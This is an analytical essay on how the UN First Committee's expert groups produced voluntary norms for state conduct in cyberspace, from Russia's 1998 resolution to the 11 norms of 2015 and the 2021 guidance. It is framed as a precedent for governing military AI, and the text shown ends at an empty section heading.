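# UN cyber norms and the First Committee route as a precedent for artificial intelligence

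## What can the First Committee and the Security Council each do?

The United Nations has dealt with the conduct of states in cyberspace since 1998, when Russia introduced a draft resolution on the subject in the First Committee (Australian Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, *Developments in the Field of Information and Telecommunications*, 2019). The First Committee is the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security, and all 193 member states sit and vote there. States have since worked in small expert groups, and later in groups open to every member, to agree on a set of voluntary rules for their use of information and communication technologies (ICT, the UN's usual term for cyber). The Security Council, the 15-member body that can make decisions binding on every member state, wrote none of those rules. Military artificial intelligence came before the First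 Committee in 2024, and how far the cyber talks are a model for it depends a good deal on what each of the two bodies has the power to do.

### Recommendations and orders

The UN Charter gives the General Assembly a very wide remit but little power over states. Articles 10 and 11, in the United Nations' *Chapter IV*, allow the Assembly to discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and to make recommendations on it to member states, the Security Council or both. Article 11 lists disarmament and the regulation of armaments among the subjects on which the Assembly may recommend principles, and this is the Charter basis for the First Committee's work. The Assembly can also make decisions about the UN's internal affairs. It approves the budget and divides the costs among members (Article 17), and it sets up the subsidiary bodies it thinks necessary (Article 22). The Assembly can therefore create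 and fund a working group on cyber conduct, but it can only recommend that states do what the group proposes.

The Security Council can give orders. Under the United Nations' *Chapter V*, member states give it "primary responsibility" for international peace and security (Article 24) and agree to carry out its decisions (Article 25). The Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. Under Article 27, a decision needs nine votes, and on any non-procedural matter a permanent member can veto it by voting against it. A permanent member that dislikes a text but does not want to block it can abstain, and the text will still pass if it gets nine votes in favour, according to the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required*.

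A party to a dispute has to abstain, but essentially only when the Council votes on peaceful settlement. When the Council considers sanctions or force under Chapter VII of the Charter, which covers threats to the peace, a permanent member can veto measures against itself. The Council therefore cannot bind any of the five permanent members, in cyberspace or elsewhere, unless that state chooses not to use its veto.

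Much of what the Security Council issues is not binding. *Security Council Action Under Chapter VII* (2008), a study by Security Council Report, a research organisation that follows the Council, found that the Council makes binding decisions mainly through resolutions and does not use presidential or press statements for them. Within a resolution, the verb "decides" signals an obligation, while "urges" does not. In resolution 1782 of 2007, the Council acted under Chapter VII but only urged the parties in Côte d'Ivoire to cooperate with its sanctions experts. Security Council Report concluded that the Council can bind states without relying on Chapter VII, although Council members have disagreed about this for decades. The Council has also imposed general duties on all states, as in resolution 1540 of 2004 on weapons of mass destruction.

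The two bodies' subjects overlap. Nothing in the Charter reserves arms questions for the Assembly, and Article 26 makes the Council responsible for drawing up plans to regulate armaments. To prevent conflicts, Article 12 bars the Assembly from making a recommendation on a "dispute or situation" while the Council is exercising its functions in it, unless the Council asks for one. On a strict reading, the Council could block Assembly recommendations on an item just by keeping it on its agenda, and in the early years both bodies read the article that way. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, traced this history in its 2004 advisory opinion on the wall that Israel was building in the occupied Palestinian territory. In 1949 the Assembly refused to recommend certain measures on Indonesia, partly because the Council was still dealing with the matter. In 1951 the Council took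 Korea off its list of matters so that the Assembly could deliberate. By 1961, though, the Assembly was adopting recommendations on the Congo while the item was still on the Council's agenda, and the UN's Legal Counsel later confirmed that the Assembly took "is exercising" to mean exercising "at this moment".

The Court accepted this practice as consistent with Article 12 and described the Council's responsibility for peace and security as primary but not necessarily exclusive. The United Nations University's *Cases of Practice* (2024) treats the opinion as support for the two bodies working on the same matter in parallel. Even without the opinion, Article 12 would be a weak obstacle to general rules, because it covers disputes and situations, and the paragraph of Article 11 on disarmament principles does not mention it. Under this wording, a Council meeting about one cyber attack would not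 stop the First Committee from recommending how all states should behave.

When a veto stops the Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace, the Assembly can also meet in an emergency special session under its 1950 resolution "Uniting for Peace" and recommend, but not require, collective measures.

### How a First Committee text becomes a resolution

A state that wants a First Committee resolution has to submit its draft under one of the committee's agenda items. Each September the General Assembly adopts its agenda and divides the items among its six Main Committees, on the advice of its steering body, the General Committee. On 12 September 2025 it gave the First Committee 19 items, according to the United Nations report on that session. Three weeks later the committee agreed to work in its usual three phases: a general debate, thematic discussions, and action on drafts.

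Any member state can table a draft resolution in the First Committee, and a handbook on Assembly procedure from the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs describes the process. The sponsor usually negotiates the draft in informal meetings during the general debate, which lasts about eight days, and tables it when the text is ready. The secretariat translates the draft into the six official languages and circulates it, and other states can co-sponsor it until it is adopted. After the general debate, the committee holds two weeks of thematic discussion in seven clusters, which range from nuclear weapons to the disarmament machinery. It spends the last week finalising drafts and voting on them, according to UN News (2018).

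The committee adopts a draft without a vote unless a state asks for one. A state can also propose amendments or ask for a separate vote on a single paragraph, which is a common way of objecting to one idea while supporting the rest. A draft passes if more states vote yes than no, and abstentions do not count, according to a note on the Assembly's rules by the secretariat of the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL (2007). A tie defeats the draft, but one with 60 votes for, 50 against and 80 abstentions would pass. States may explain their votes, and their explanations go into a verbatim record, which no other Main Committee has, according to the United Nations' *Disarmament and International Security (First Committee)*. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs reported that the committee adopted 50 to 70 resolutions a year, about half of them by consensus.

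If a draft resolution involves spending, a committee may not recommend it without a cost estimate from the Secretary-General, and the Assembly may not vote on it until the Fifth Committee, which handles the budget, has had a chance to report on the cost. The United Nations' *Documents relating to programme budget implications* contains this rule. A companion guide for delegates, the United Nations' *Overview of Programme Budget Implications process by the Main Committees* (2018), gives examples of wording that may trigger costs, such as a request for a new report or a decision to convene an open-ended working group. Sponsors sometimes add "within existing resources" in the hope of avoiding a budget review, but according to the guide, the phrase does not rule one out.

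Last, the same 193 states vote in the plenary. For recommendations on the maintenance of international peace and security, Article 18 of the Charter requires a larger majority there than in the committee, two thirds of those voting. A draft that narrowly passed the committee could in principle fail in the plenary.

Most of a resolution's practical effect comes from the work it starts. The least demanding option is for the Assembly to ask the Secretary-General to collect and publish the views of member states. It invited such views on ICT security year after year following Russia's first draft. The Assembly can also set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) or an Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), or create a permanent body such as the Global Mechanism, the forum on ICT security that held its first session in March 2026. The Mechanism is a subsidiary body of the Assembly and reports to the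 First Committee, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*.

### Expert groups and open-ended groups

A GGE is a small, closed group of experts appointed by selected governments. An OEWG is open to every member state. "Open-ended" refers to who may join, so an OEWG can still have a fixed end date. According to the fact sheet from the Australian Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, there were six GGEs on ICT between 2004 and 2021. The first three had 15 members each, the fourth had 20 and the last two had 25. In December 2018 the Assembly created both the sixth GGE and the first OEWG on ICT, and their periods of work overlapped, so the two formats can be compared.

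| | GGE | OEWG |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Experts from 15 to 25 states | All member states that wish to take part |
| Openness | Closed meetings; the 2019–2021 group also held consultations with other states and regional organisations | Open to all states; the first group also planned a meeting with industry, civil society and academia |
| Decision rule | Consensus | Consensus in practice |
| Output | A report with recommendations to the Assembly | A report with recommendations to the Assembly |

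GGE and OEWG reports look the same on paper but differ in standing. Diplomats prize "agreed language", wording from earlier resolutions that they can fall back on when talks stall. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs notes that wording from a smaller subsidiary body carries less weight than wording from an Assembly resolution, and that a resolution adopted by consensus carries more weight than one that went to a vote. A GGE report therefore needs an Assembly resolution to raise its standing. After 20 experts agreed on a report in 2015, the Assembly unanimously adopted resolution 70/237, in which it welcomed the report and called on all member states to be guided by it. An OEWG involves the whole membership from the start.

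### Majorities can start a group but not finish its work

Consensus in the UN means adoption without a formal objection from any participant, which is less than unanimity. UNCITRAL gives the example of France, which in 1987 let a recommendation on a draft convention pass by consensus but put on record that it thought the draft had shortcomings. The main part of the General Assembly's rules of procedure covers only voting. Consensus appears in an annex, where a special committee called it desirable when it helps settle differences in a lasting way. In practice, UN bodies use consensus far more than the rules suggest. UNCITRAL agreed in 1968 to vote whenever consensus failed, but held only one formal vote in the next four decades, on whether to reopen a decision about moving its secretariat to Vienna.

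If a single objection can stop a report, every participant has a kind of veto. In a GGE of 25, 25 states can block a report, and in an OEWG up to 193 can. Opening the format to everyone gives this power to more states without weakening it. Two of the first five GGEs on ICT, those of 2004–2005 and 2016–2017, ended without a consensus report.

The resolution that creates a group, by contrast, can pass by majority over the objections of a minority. A state that voted against creating a group can then take its seat there and refuse to agree to the report, although in a GGE it may not have a seat. States can also use the consensus requirement to block procedural decisions. Digital Watch reports that at the Global Mechanism's opening session in 2026, Russia, supported by Iran, China and others, argued that even appointing leaders for its thematic groups required consensus, while a broad coalition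 of states wanted to leave the appointments to the chair.

When a few states block consensus, a determined majority can take the text back to the Assembly and vote. This happened with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, after Syria, Iran and North Korea objected to the final text at a negotiating conference that worked by consensus. A few days later the Assembly adopted the treaty by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions, according to Dipublico's *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?*. This can work fairly well for a treaty, because willing states can ratify it and apply it among themselves. It works less well for voluntary rules on cyber operations, because their value depends mostly on whether the states with the strongest capabilities accept them, and outvoting those states does little to restrain them.

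### What a voluntary, non-binding norm is

*The United Nations, Cyberspace and International Peace and Security* (2017), a study from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), defines a norm as "a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity". "Voluntary" and "non-binding" mean that a state accepts the standard as a political commitment. If the state ignores it, other states can protest, name the culprit or retaliate lawfully, but departing from the norm does not in itself break international law.

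A treaty, by contrast, creates legal obligations, but only for the states that join it. Customary international law forms when states generally follow a practice in the belief that the law requires it, and it can bind states that never signed a treaty. A binding Security Council decision is the quickest of all because it obliges every member state at once, including those that had no vote on it, but any of the five permanent members can veto it.

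The GGE reports contain both law and voluntary norms. UNIDIR describes the groups as working on "the binding and non-binding norms" that apply to states' use of ICT. When the 2013 group agreed that the UN Charter applies in cyberspace, it restated law that already bound states. The 2015 group recommended 11 voluntary norms, which add expectations beyond that law. A single cyber operation can therefore violate both the law and the norms, and the Charter still binds a state that rejects the norms.

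Voluntary norms can also become law. The Institute of International Law (1987), an association of international lawyers, classed resolutions as "law-developing" if they contribute to the creation of custom or set out rules for a future treaty. How much weight a resolution has in that process is disputed. Draft conclusions debated at the International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, treated resolutions only as evidence of customary law. One objection was that this gave them too small a role, since the International Court of Justice had treated a General Assembly declaration on friendly relations between states as customary law. Even on the more generous view, the cyber norms are not yet customary law. States would have to follow them in practice because they believe the law requires it, and a text that its own drafters labelled voluntary is poor evidence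 of that belief.

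## Why did state cyber conduct go to the First Committee?

Russia first tried to reach an understanding with the United States alone. In 1998 its diplomats sought a joint presidential statement on international information security. *Developments in the Field of Information and Telecommunication* (Tikk-Ringas, 2012), a short history of the First Committee's work on ICT, reports that the statement the two countries issued on 2 September contained much less on the subject than the Russian diplomats had hoped for. Three weeks later Russia took the subject to the United Nations.

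### Russia's letter and resolution 53/70

In *Letter dated 23 September 1998 from the Permanent Representative*, Sergei Lavrov (1998), then Russia's ambassador to the UN, forwarded to the Secretary-General a letter from the Russian foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, and a draft resolution. Ivanov warned of "information wars", in which one country damages another's information resources and systems while protecting its own. He thought the effect of an "information weapon" might be comparable to that of weapons of mass destruction. He granted that the threat was perhaps only potential for now, but he wanted preventive measures before it fed a new arms race.

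Ivanov asked the UN to circulate the draft under a long-standing General Assembly agenda item on the role of science and technology in international security and disarmament. The item belonged to the First Committee, where India traditionally sponsored a resolution on the same theme. Russia therefore did not need a new agenda item in 1998. The last paragraph of its draft proposed a separate one for the following year.

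Russia toned down the draft before the committee acted on it. Russia introduced a second version on 28 October, according to the United Nations' *Texts Address, Among Others, Information Security, Security Assurances to Non-Nuclear-Weapon States* (1998), and then revised that version too. Each version invited states to send the Secretary-General their views on three questions, and the changes are clearest in those questions.

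| Question to states | Draft of 23 September | Draft of 28 October | Resolution 53/70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General view | Problems in the military use of information technologies | Information security issues in general | Information security issues in general |
| Terms to define | "Information weapon", "information war" and other hostile uses | Basic notions, including unauthorised interference and misuse | Basic notions, including unauthorised interference and misuse |
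| Possible rules | Legal regimes to prohibit particularly dangerous information weapons; measures against information terrorism and crime | Legal regimes to secure global systems and combat information terrorism and crime | Principles to improve the security of global systems and help combat information terrorism and crime |

References to weapons were dropped from the draft's questions in October. The last revision replaced "legal regimes" with "principles", which left open whether the result would be binding. The final preamble also omits the comparison with weapons of mass destruction. The First Committee adopted the text without a vote on 5 November, as its report shows, and the General Assembly adopted it as resolution 53/70 on 4 December, also without a vote.

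The published drafts do not show who asked for these changes. Western states are the most likely source, because the deleted passages match what they later objected to.

In 1998 Russia asked the First Committee whether legal regimes were advisable, and the committee reached consensus on a weakened version of the question. Later accounts sometimes make the proposal sound more ambitious. James A. Lewis, a cyber policy specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, writes in *UN Norms* (2026), a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that Russia proposed a binding agreement and did not get consensus. Russia may well have wanted a binding agreement, but its 1998 proposal did not ask for one.

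### What each side meant by security

Russia's idea of "information security" covered information itself as well as the networks that carry it. This is not obvious from the 1998 draft, but a year later, in a reply to the Secretary-General quoted by Tikk-Ringas, Russia listed "the mass manipulation of a State's population" to destabilise society among the threats, and counted "individual and social consciousness" as part of the information area. On this reading, a hostile broadcast or website could be as much a security problem as an attack on a power grid. By 2000 Russia was writing of an "obvious need" for international legal regulation.

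The United States and its allies wanted to discuss only infrastructure and networks. The United States gave its fullest statement of the early years in a reply dated 13 July 2004, printed in the United Nations' *Los avances en la información y las telecomunicaciones* (2004). It argued that a convention limiting information technologies would implicitly give governments the right to block information from abroad that they considered politically, socially or culturally destabilising. It said this would go against the free flow of information and cited Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects the right to seek and share information across borders.

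The United States also argued in its reply that the main threat came from organised criminals, hackers and terrorists, and it wanted states to outlaw the misuse of computers and protect their own critical systems. It recommended the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, which it had signed along with 34 other states, as a model for national laws. It considered a new convention on military uses entirely unnecessary because the law of armed conflict already required necessity, proportionality and limits on collateral damage.

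Both positions also suited the military interests of the states that held them. The 1991 Gulf War had shown that the United States had a large lead in military information technology. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who was Estonia's ambassador for cyber diplomacy and its expert in the 2019–2021 GGE, connects Russia's initiative to that lead in *The Evolution of the UN Group of Governmental Experts on Cyber Issues* (2021). Lewis says more bluntly that Russia wanted to constrain the United States in a technology where Russia was far behind.

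Some evidence from the time supports this. In August 1999 UNIDIR and the UN's disarmament department held a private meeting in Geneva for more than 60 participants from over 40 countries. According to UNIDIR's summary, a few major powers had built up capabilities for information operations, objected to limits on them and wanted to stay free to use them, while states that felt vulnerable wanted multilateral restraints. The summary does not name the powers, and it does not prove that the American concern for free expression was a pretext, since a state can sincerely hold a principle that also benefits it.

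### The expert group of 2004–2005

For several years the annual resolution produced little except written replies. The United States, Australia and the EU countries were unenthusiastic about debating disarmament in ICT, and in 1999 the United States called it premature to draw up overarching principles. In 2001 Russia proposed an expert group to move beyond the exchange of letters. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to study threats and possible cooperative measures with the help of such a group, and the first GGE on ICT met in July 2004.

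The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field of Information* (2005) lists experts from all five permanent members of the Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and from Belarus, Brazil, Germany, India, Jordan, Malaysia, Mali, Mexico, the Republic of Korea and South Africa. The experts unanimously elected Andrey Krutskikh of the Russian foreign ministry as chair. They met for a week in New York in July 2004, a week in Geneva the following spring and two weeks in New York in July 2005.

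The governments had sent experts from different fields. China's expert worked on arms control and Russia's on disarmament, while the British expert ran an information security team at the trade department and the Mexican expert managed information security for the federal police. South Africa sent a major general. The American, Michele Markoff, coordinated the international protection of critical infrastructure at the State Department. Job titles are weak evidence, but these fit the disagreement over whether the subject was weapons, crime or the upkeep of networks.

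The experts did not reach consensus, and the group ended without a report. Tikk-Ringas reports Krutskikh as saying that Russia, China, Brazil and Belarus defended states' right to secure their own information without limitations, and wanted a new international regime. The United States and European countries rejected any reference to disarmament in the report. Krutskikh also mentioned different readings of existing international law and a lack of time, and complained that even with translation the experts "spoke different languages" on the essential issues.

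Accounts differ on who was to blame for the group's failure. The Secretary-General's report on the group attributes it to "the complexity of the issues involved" and names no state. Lewis blames American opposition. Tiirmaa-Klaar blames the permanent members' unwillingness to agree on a direction, and adds that few other governments cared much about the subject then. Krutskikh was hardly a neutral witness, since he chaired the group and also represented one of the two camps, but even he placed the Europeans beside the Americans on disarmament. American opposition alone is therefore probably too simple an explanation. Russia's side was asking for a new regime that the other side had rejected in writing during the week of the group's first session.

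After this the United States began to vote against the resolution. Tikk-Ringas reports that it was the only state to do so from 2005 to 2008, and the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, also recorded it as the sole opponent in the committee in 2005. Russia meanwhile opened the text to co-sponsors and gained 30 over the same years. The resolution kept passing despite the American votes, and the 2005 version provided for a second expert group, to begin in 2009. The United States joined that group too.

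### Why the First Committee and not the Security Council?

The only explanation the documents directly establish is that Russia chose the First Committee. Ivanov described the problem as one of weapons and an arms race, and asked for the draft to go under an existing disarmament item. After the Assembly accepted the text, the subject had its own agenda item and came back each year.

The committee states chose depended on how they framed the issue. They took the criminal misuse of information technology to the Third Committee, which deals with social and human rights questions, and the "global culture of cybersecurity" to the Second Committee, which deals with economic ones. The United States preferred the texts from those two committees, and in its 2004 reply it asked the expert group to emphasise them. At the Geneva meeting in 1999, participants were still debating whether the General Assembly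 was a suitable forum and, if so, which committee to use. The choice of the First Committee was therefore contested, and Russia prevailed partly because it brought the issue there first.

The absence of a crisis helps to explain why the Security Council stayed out. The Council usually responds to particular disputes and threats, and Ivanov himself had described this threat as potential. According to Tiirmaa-Klaar, top officials and diplomats paid little attention to cyber threats before 2007. That year, waves of attacks flooded Estonian banks, media and government websites with traffic for three weeks during a dispute with Russia over a Soviet war memorial. The absence of a crisis explains the first decade well enough, but it does less to explain why the rule-making stayed in the First Committee after Estonia, and after the cyber attacks that accompanied Russia's war with Georgia in 2008,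 although by then states had an established process to return to. The Council can also make general rules without a crisis, as its 2004 resolution on weapons of mass destruction shows.

Another common explanation is that the Security Council's permanent members are themselves leading cyber powers. This is plausible, because the veto would have made the Council a poor place for Russia to try to restrain the United States. But this reasoning is an inference from the voting rules, and Ivanov's letter does not include it. Rivalry among the permanent members also obstructed the first GGE, where none of them had a formal veto, so it better explains the lack of strong rules in any forum than the choice of the First Committee.

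Other states' wish to take part is a weak explanation for why the subject went to the First Committee, because there was little sign of it in 1998. Russia was the only sponsor of its October 1998 draft, while the texts on small arms and conventional weapons that day had dozens, and the first expert group had room for only 15 states. After the first group failed, Russia encouraged states that had been left out to join the next one, and by 2012 more than 50 states had contributed to the discussions. Demand for participation later did much to keep the subject in the General Assembly and, from 2018, to open the talks to every member.

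No proposal for Security Council action appears in Ivanov's letter, the American reply of 2004 or the Secretary-General's report on the first GGE. UNIDIR's summary of the Geneva meeting names the G8, Interpol, the International Telecommunication Union and three Assembly committees as possible forums, but not the Council. As late as 2012, Tikk-Ringas found it somewhat surprising that nobody had asked in the First Committee how serious a cyber attack must be to justify the Council's involvement, though people outside diplomacy often discussed it. Someone could have suggested Council action privately without it appearing in these papers, but on the public record states argued over which committees and organisations should take up the subject, and the Council was not among the options.

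### Is a disarmament committee the wrong place?

Lewis argues that placing the talks in the First Committee "now hampers progress". Lewis sees crime, espionage and warfare as the main cyber problems and says the UN groups have not properly addressed any of them. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime handles cybercrime, and states have agreed on a separate binding convention on it. Negotiators routinely leave out espionage and have discussed offensive operations only in general terms. Lewis holds that the committee lacks both the mandate and the intellectual groundwork to address espionage and warfare.

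The disarmament tradition also supplied tools that were poorly suited to cyber operations. Cold War confidence-building measures, practical steps to lower the risk of misunderstanding between states, relied on advance notice, numerical ceilings and geographic limits. An army can announce an exercise in advance, but announcing a cyber operation would probably ruin it, because such operations depend on secrecy and surprise. The participants in Geneva had recognized part of this problem in 1999, when they concluded that existing approaches to arms control were unlikely to limit what states developed.

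The point about tools is persuasive, but the one about the mandate is less so, at least for warfare, since the committee's name includes international security. Much of Lewis's evidence also concerns what the major powers will tolerate. Lewis writes that no major power is willing to renounce offensive cyber operations and that powerful states do not want the committee to take up espionage or warfare. They would presumably raise the same objections in any other forum. Lewis would like greater use of the Security Council, but China, Russia and the United States could protect themselves there with their vetoes.

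The stronger argument for using the First Committee is close to the one Tikk-Ringas made in 2012, that its mandate, position and membership together made it a unique forum for the gravest threats. The simpler argument, that no other universal forum was available, is wrong if taken literally, because the Second and Third Committees have the same members. The Third Committee could discuss fraud and hacking, but it was poorly suited to discussing one state's military operations against another. Governments that had thought the First Committee a remote place for the subject around 1999 gradually accepted that the gravest threats were its niche.

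Narrowing the First Committee's talks was an alternative to moving them. Brazil recommended separating crime and terrorism from cyberwarfare so that the committee could concentrate on peace and security, and Tikk-Ringas suggested much the same.

The second expert group is the best available test of how much the venue mattered. It worked under the same committee in 2009–2010, again with Krutskikh as chair, and agreed on a short report. By then Estonia and Georgia had suffered cyberattacks, and the Obama administration was more cooperative than its predecessor. Treating the issue as disarmament probably made agreement harder in 2005, but it did not prevent agreement in 2010.

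## How did the expert groups agree on norms, and what do the norms say?

The second expert group reached consensus in July 2010 by attempting very little. Its 15 members, who again included experts from all five permanent members of the Security Council, wrote roughly three pages, mostly on threats. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2010) ends with five recommendations: more dialogue on norms for states' use of ICT, confidence-building measures, exchanges of information about national laws and strategies, help for less developed countries, and work on common definitions. It does not ask states to refrain from any kind of cyber operation.

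Even so, they got further than the first group. They acknowledged increasing reports that states were developing ICT for warfare and intelligence, and they worried about proxies, groups that carry out attacks on someone else's behalf. James Lewis, who later criticized the First Committee route, had advised this group and the next two for UNIDIR.

The compromise on norms consists of two sentences in the report. In the first, the experts observed that existing agreements already include norms relevant to ICT, which suited the United States and its allies. In the second, they left room for additional norms to develop over time, which suited Russia. The report does not show who asked for either sentence, so this interpretation is based on each side's earlier statements. The second sentence was repeated almost word for word in the reports of 2013, 2015 and 2021, and so far the Western states have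 given up little by accepting it. According to Kastelic's (2026) UNIDIR history of the second OEWG, *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*, states proposed several new norms between 2021 and 2025 but agreed on none.

### 2013: existing law applies

The third group, also of 15 experts, agreed in June 2013 that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies to the use of ICT (UN General Assembly, *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts*, 2013). According to the Arms Control Association's *The UN Takes a Big Step Forward on Cybersecurity*, this was the first time governmental experts at the UN had agreed on a substantial set of recommendations for how states should behave in cyberspace.

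After 2013 a government could no longer easily argue that cyberspace lies outside international law. But the experts left for further study how the law applies, so governments could still dispute most of the details. For example, the experts did not say how much damage a cyber attack must do before it counts as a use of force.

*Parabasis* (Tikk and Kerttunen, 2018) gives the fullest inside account of the bargaining. Eneken Tikk, who published the 2012 history of the First Committee talks as Tikk-Ringas, advised Estonia's expert in three successive groups. In this account, Russia gave way on its oldest demand, a new treaty, and accepted the American and British view that existing law was sufficient.

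The text contains several things that Russia and China wanted, though Tikk and Kerttunen do not describe an explicit exchange. The experts affirmed that state sovereignty applies to states' ICT activities and to the infrastructure on their territory. They also noted a draft code of conduct that China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan had circulated in 2011. (To "note" a document at the UN is to acknowledge it without approving it.) The Western states got a paragraph on human rights directly after the one on sovereignty. The experts did not settle what sovereignty means. Russia and China understand it to include a right to stop information at the border, which the United States had objected to in 2004.

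### 2015: norms separate from law

The fourth group had 20 members and met for four weeks between July 2014 and June 2015. Its main achievement was the list of 11 norms in the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). Several were norms the US government had been promoting, as Grigsby noted in *The 2015 GGE Report*. Grigsby also noted that the text reused a good deal of language from earlier reports. Just Security reported that some people called the report an American diplomatic victory.

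The group also changed what "norm" meant. In 2013 the experts had put norms and international law under one heading and written mainly of norms "derived from existing international law". In 2015 they gave law its own section and labelled the norms voluntary and non-binding. Tikk and Kerttunen give two reasons for the split. It prevented anyone from using disagreement over how a legal rule applied as proof that the world needed a treaty. It also let allies disagree about the law without holding up the report. Germany and other EU states, for instance, hold that a state has a legal duty of "due diligence" to stop others from using its territory to cause harm abroad. The United States and the United Kingdom do not accept this as established law, but all these states could accept the idea as a voluntary norm.

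The separation between norms and law was incomplete because the section on voluntary norms kept the old heading "norms, rules and principles". According to Kastelic, this caused some of the later confusion between what states expect of each other and what the law requires.

The section on law is the most carefully drafted. Article 51 of the Charter recognises an "inherent right" of self-defence, and the United States and its allies wanted to confirm that it covers cyber attacks. China has argued that mentioning Article 51 or international humanitarian law (the law that governs conduct in war) would make cyber conflict look legitimate. The experts therefore noted the inherent right of states to take measures "as recognized in the Charter", without using the word "self-defence". They also listed the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction (between military and civilian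 targets) "where applicable", without naming international humanitarian law as their source. This wording let Western lawyers read self-defence and the law of war into the text, while Chinese diplomats could truthfully say that it mentioned neither. The next group had instructions to work out how the law applies, but it broke up in 2017 without a report.

The experts also addressed the concerns of states that feared false accusations. They wrote that accusations of wrongful acts "should be substantiated", and that tracing an attack to a state's territory may not be enough to blame that state.

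### Resolution 70/237

Formally, the 2015 report was advice from 20 experts to the Secretary-General until the UN General Assembly, in resolution 70/237, called on member states "to be guided" by it. The Assembly did not copy the norms into the resolution, and its call covers the whole report, including the section on law. After the 2010 report, the Assembly had only invited states to take the experts' recommendations into account when they sent in their views.

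Russia introduced the draft resolution on 30 October 2015 on behalf of 25 states, including China and the United States, according to the First Committee's report on the item. Almost 60 more states joined later, including France and the United Kingdom, so all five permanent members of the Security Council sponsored the text. Ten years earlier, the United States had been the only state to vote against the resolution on this subject. The committee adopted the 2015 draft without a vote on 6 November, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 23 December, according to the UN's record of the resolution.

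The resolution still describes the norms as voluntary and non-binding. Its preamble attributes this description to the 2013 report, although that report's section on norms uses neither word. But the resolution changed the political position of the states that had not been among the 20. Each of them had let the text pass, so it could no longer dismiss the norms as an agreement made by others.

Those states had no part in drafting the norms, however, and some later objected. Kastelic reports that Cuba and Iran argued in the second OEWG that the 2015 process had not been inclusive enough to reflect universal agreement. This procedural objection is reasonable, though weaker from Cuba, which had co-sponsored the resolution. A state that accepts a finished text by consensus has had much less influence on it than one that helped write it. Kastelic found no state on record explicitly opposing the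 norms themselves.

### 2021: guidance on each norm

The sixth group had 25 members and held two of its four formal sessions online because of the pandemic. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021) left the wording of the 11 norms essentially unchanged and added several paragraphs of guidance to each, as an "additional layer of understanding". The experts also recorded a worrying increase in states' use of covert information campaigns to influence other states. Russia had raised a similar concern about manipulated populations in 1999, and by 2021 Western states shared it.

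The compromises of 2021 have to be inferred from the text, which pairs points that suited some states with points that suited others. The experts named international humanitarian law, which the 2015 group had avoided doing, and said that it applies only in armed conflict. They added that recalling its principles "by no means legitimizes or encourages conflict", which answers China's objection. They gave detailed guidance on the existing norms, which suited states that wanted to carry them out, but also noted that states might develop additional binding obligations in future, "if appropriate", which suited Russia. On attribution, they repeated that accusations should be substantiated and recommended that states compare their approaches to attributing incidents.

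The experts made less progress on self-defence. The report's sentence on the UN Charter is nearly identical to the one from 2015 and still does not contain the word "self-defence". The CyberPeace Institute, a non-governmental organisation in Geneva, welcomed the report as a compromise on the whole Charter, including Article 51, which covers self-defence. The sentence does include that article by implication, and the compromise was an advance on the failure of 2017.

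### The four-part framework

The 2021 experts described the results of all the successful groups as a "cumulative and evolving framework" for responsible state behaviour. The framework has four parts: international law, the 11 norms, confidence-building measures and capacity-building. The confidence-building measures include a directory of contact points, so officials know whom to call during an incident. Capacity-building means training, equipment and legal advice for states that lack them.

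The parts depend on one another. A state cannot answer a request for help if nobody knows where to send it, and it cannot stop an attack from its own networks without people who can find the source. The 2015 group admitted that developing countries might be unable to carry out the norms until they acquired the capacity. The admission gave poorer states a reason to accept the norms, since the same report recommended assistance for such states. It also gave them an excuse for inaction, because other governments cannot easily tell whether a state is unable or unwilling to act.

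The word "framework" can also make the result sound firmer than it is. Of its parts, only international law is binding, and the experts found that part the hardest to agree on.

### The 11 norms

The 2015 report labels the norms (a) to (k). The table puts them in plain words, with an example of the guidance from 2021.

| Norm | What states should do | Guidance from 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| **Restraints** | | |
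| (f) | Not carry out or knowingly support cyber activity that breaches their legal obligations and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its services to the public | Review and oversee operations that may affect another state's infrastructure |
| (k) | Not harm another state's computer emergency response teams, and not use their own for malicious activity abroad | Declare publicly that they will not misuse these teams |
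| (b) | Weigh all relevant information about an incident, including the difficulty of attribution | Consult the state from which the activity seems to come |
| (e) | Respect UN resolutions on human rights online, including privacy and free expression | Recognise the harm that arbitrary or unlawful mass surveillance can do |
| **Positive duties** | | |
| (a) | Cooperate to make ICT more secure and prevent harmful practices | Set up national structures for managing crises |
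| (c) | Not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts | Take reasonable steps once aware of the activity |
| (d) | Consider how best to cooperate against criminal and terrorist use of ICT | Develop procedures for handling online evidence |
| (g) | Protect their own critical infrastructure | Decide which sectors are critical |
| (h) | Answer appropriate requests for help when critical infrastructure is under attack, and curb such attacks from their own territory | Use common templates for requests and replies |
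| (i) | Take reasonable steps to secure the supply chain, and try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and hidden functions | Require vendors to build in security |
| (j) | Encourage responsible reporting of software vulnerabilities and share remedies | Consider legal protection for security researchers |

Norm (c) is worded as a prohibition, but in practice a government follows it by acting against whoever is misusing its networks. Only norms (f) and (k) explicitly rule out certain operations by a state against others. Norm (k), which protects emergency response teams, is the more straightforward of the two. These teams detect and contain attacks, and every state has some interest in sparing them, much as armies have an interest in sparing medics. Most of the other norms concern defence and cooperation, which were easier subjects for governments building offensive capabilities.

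### What the wording costs in a case

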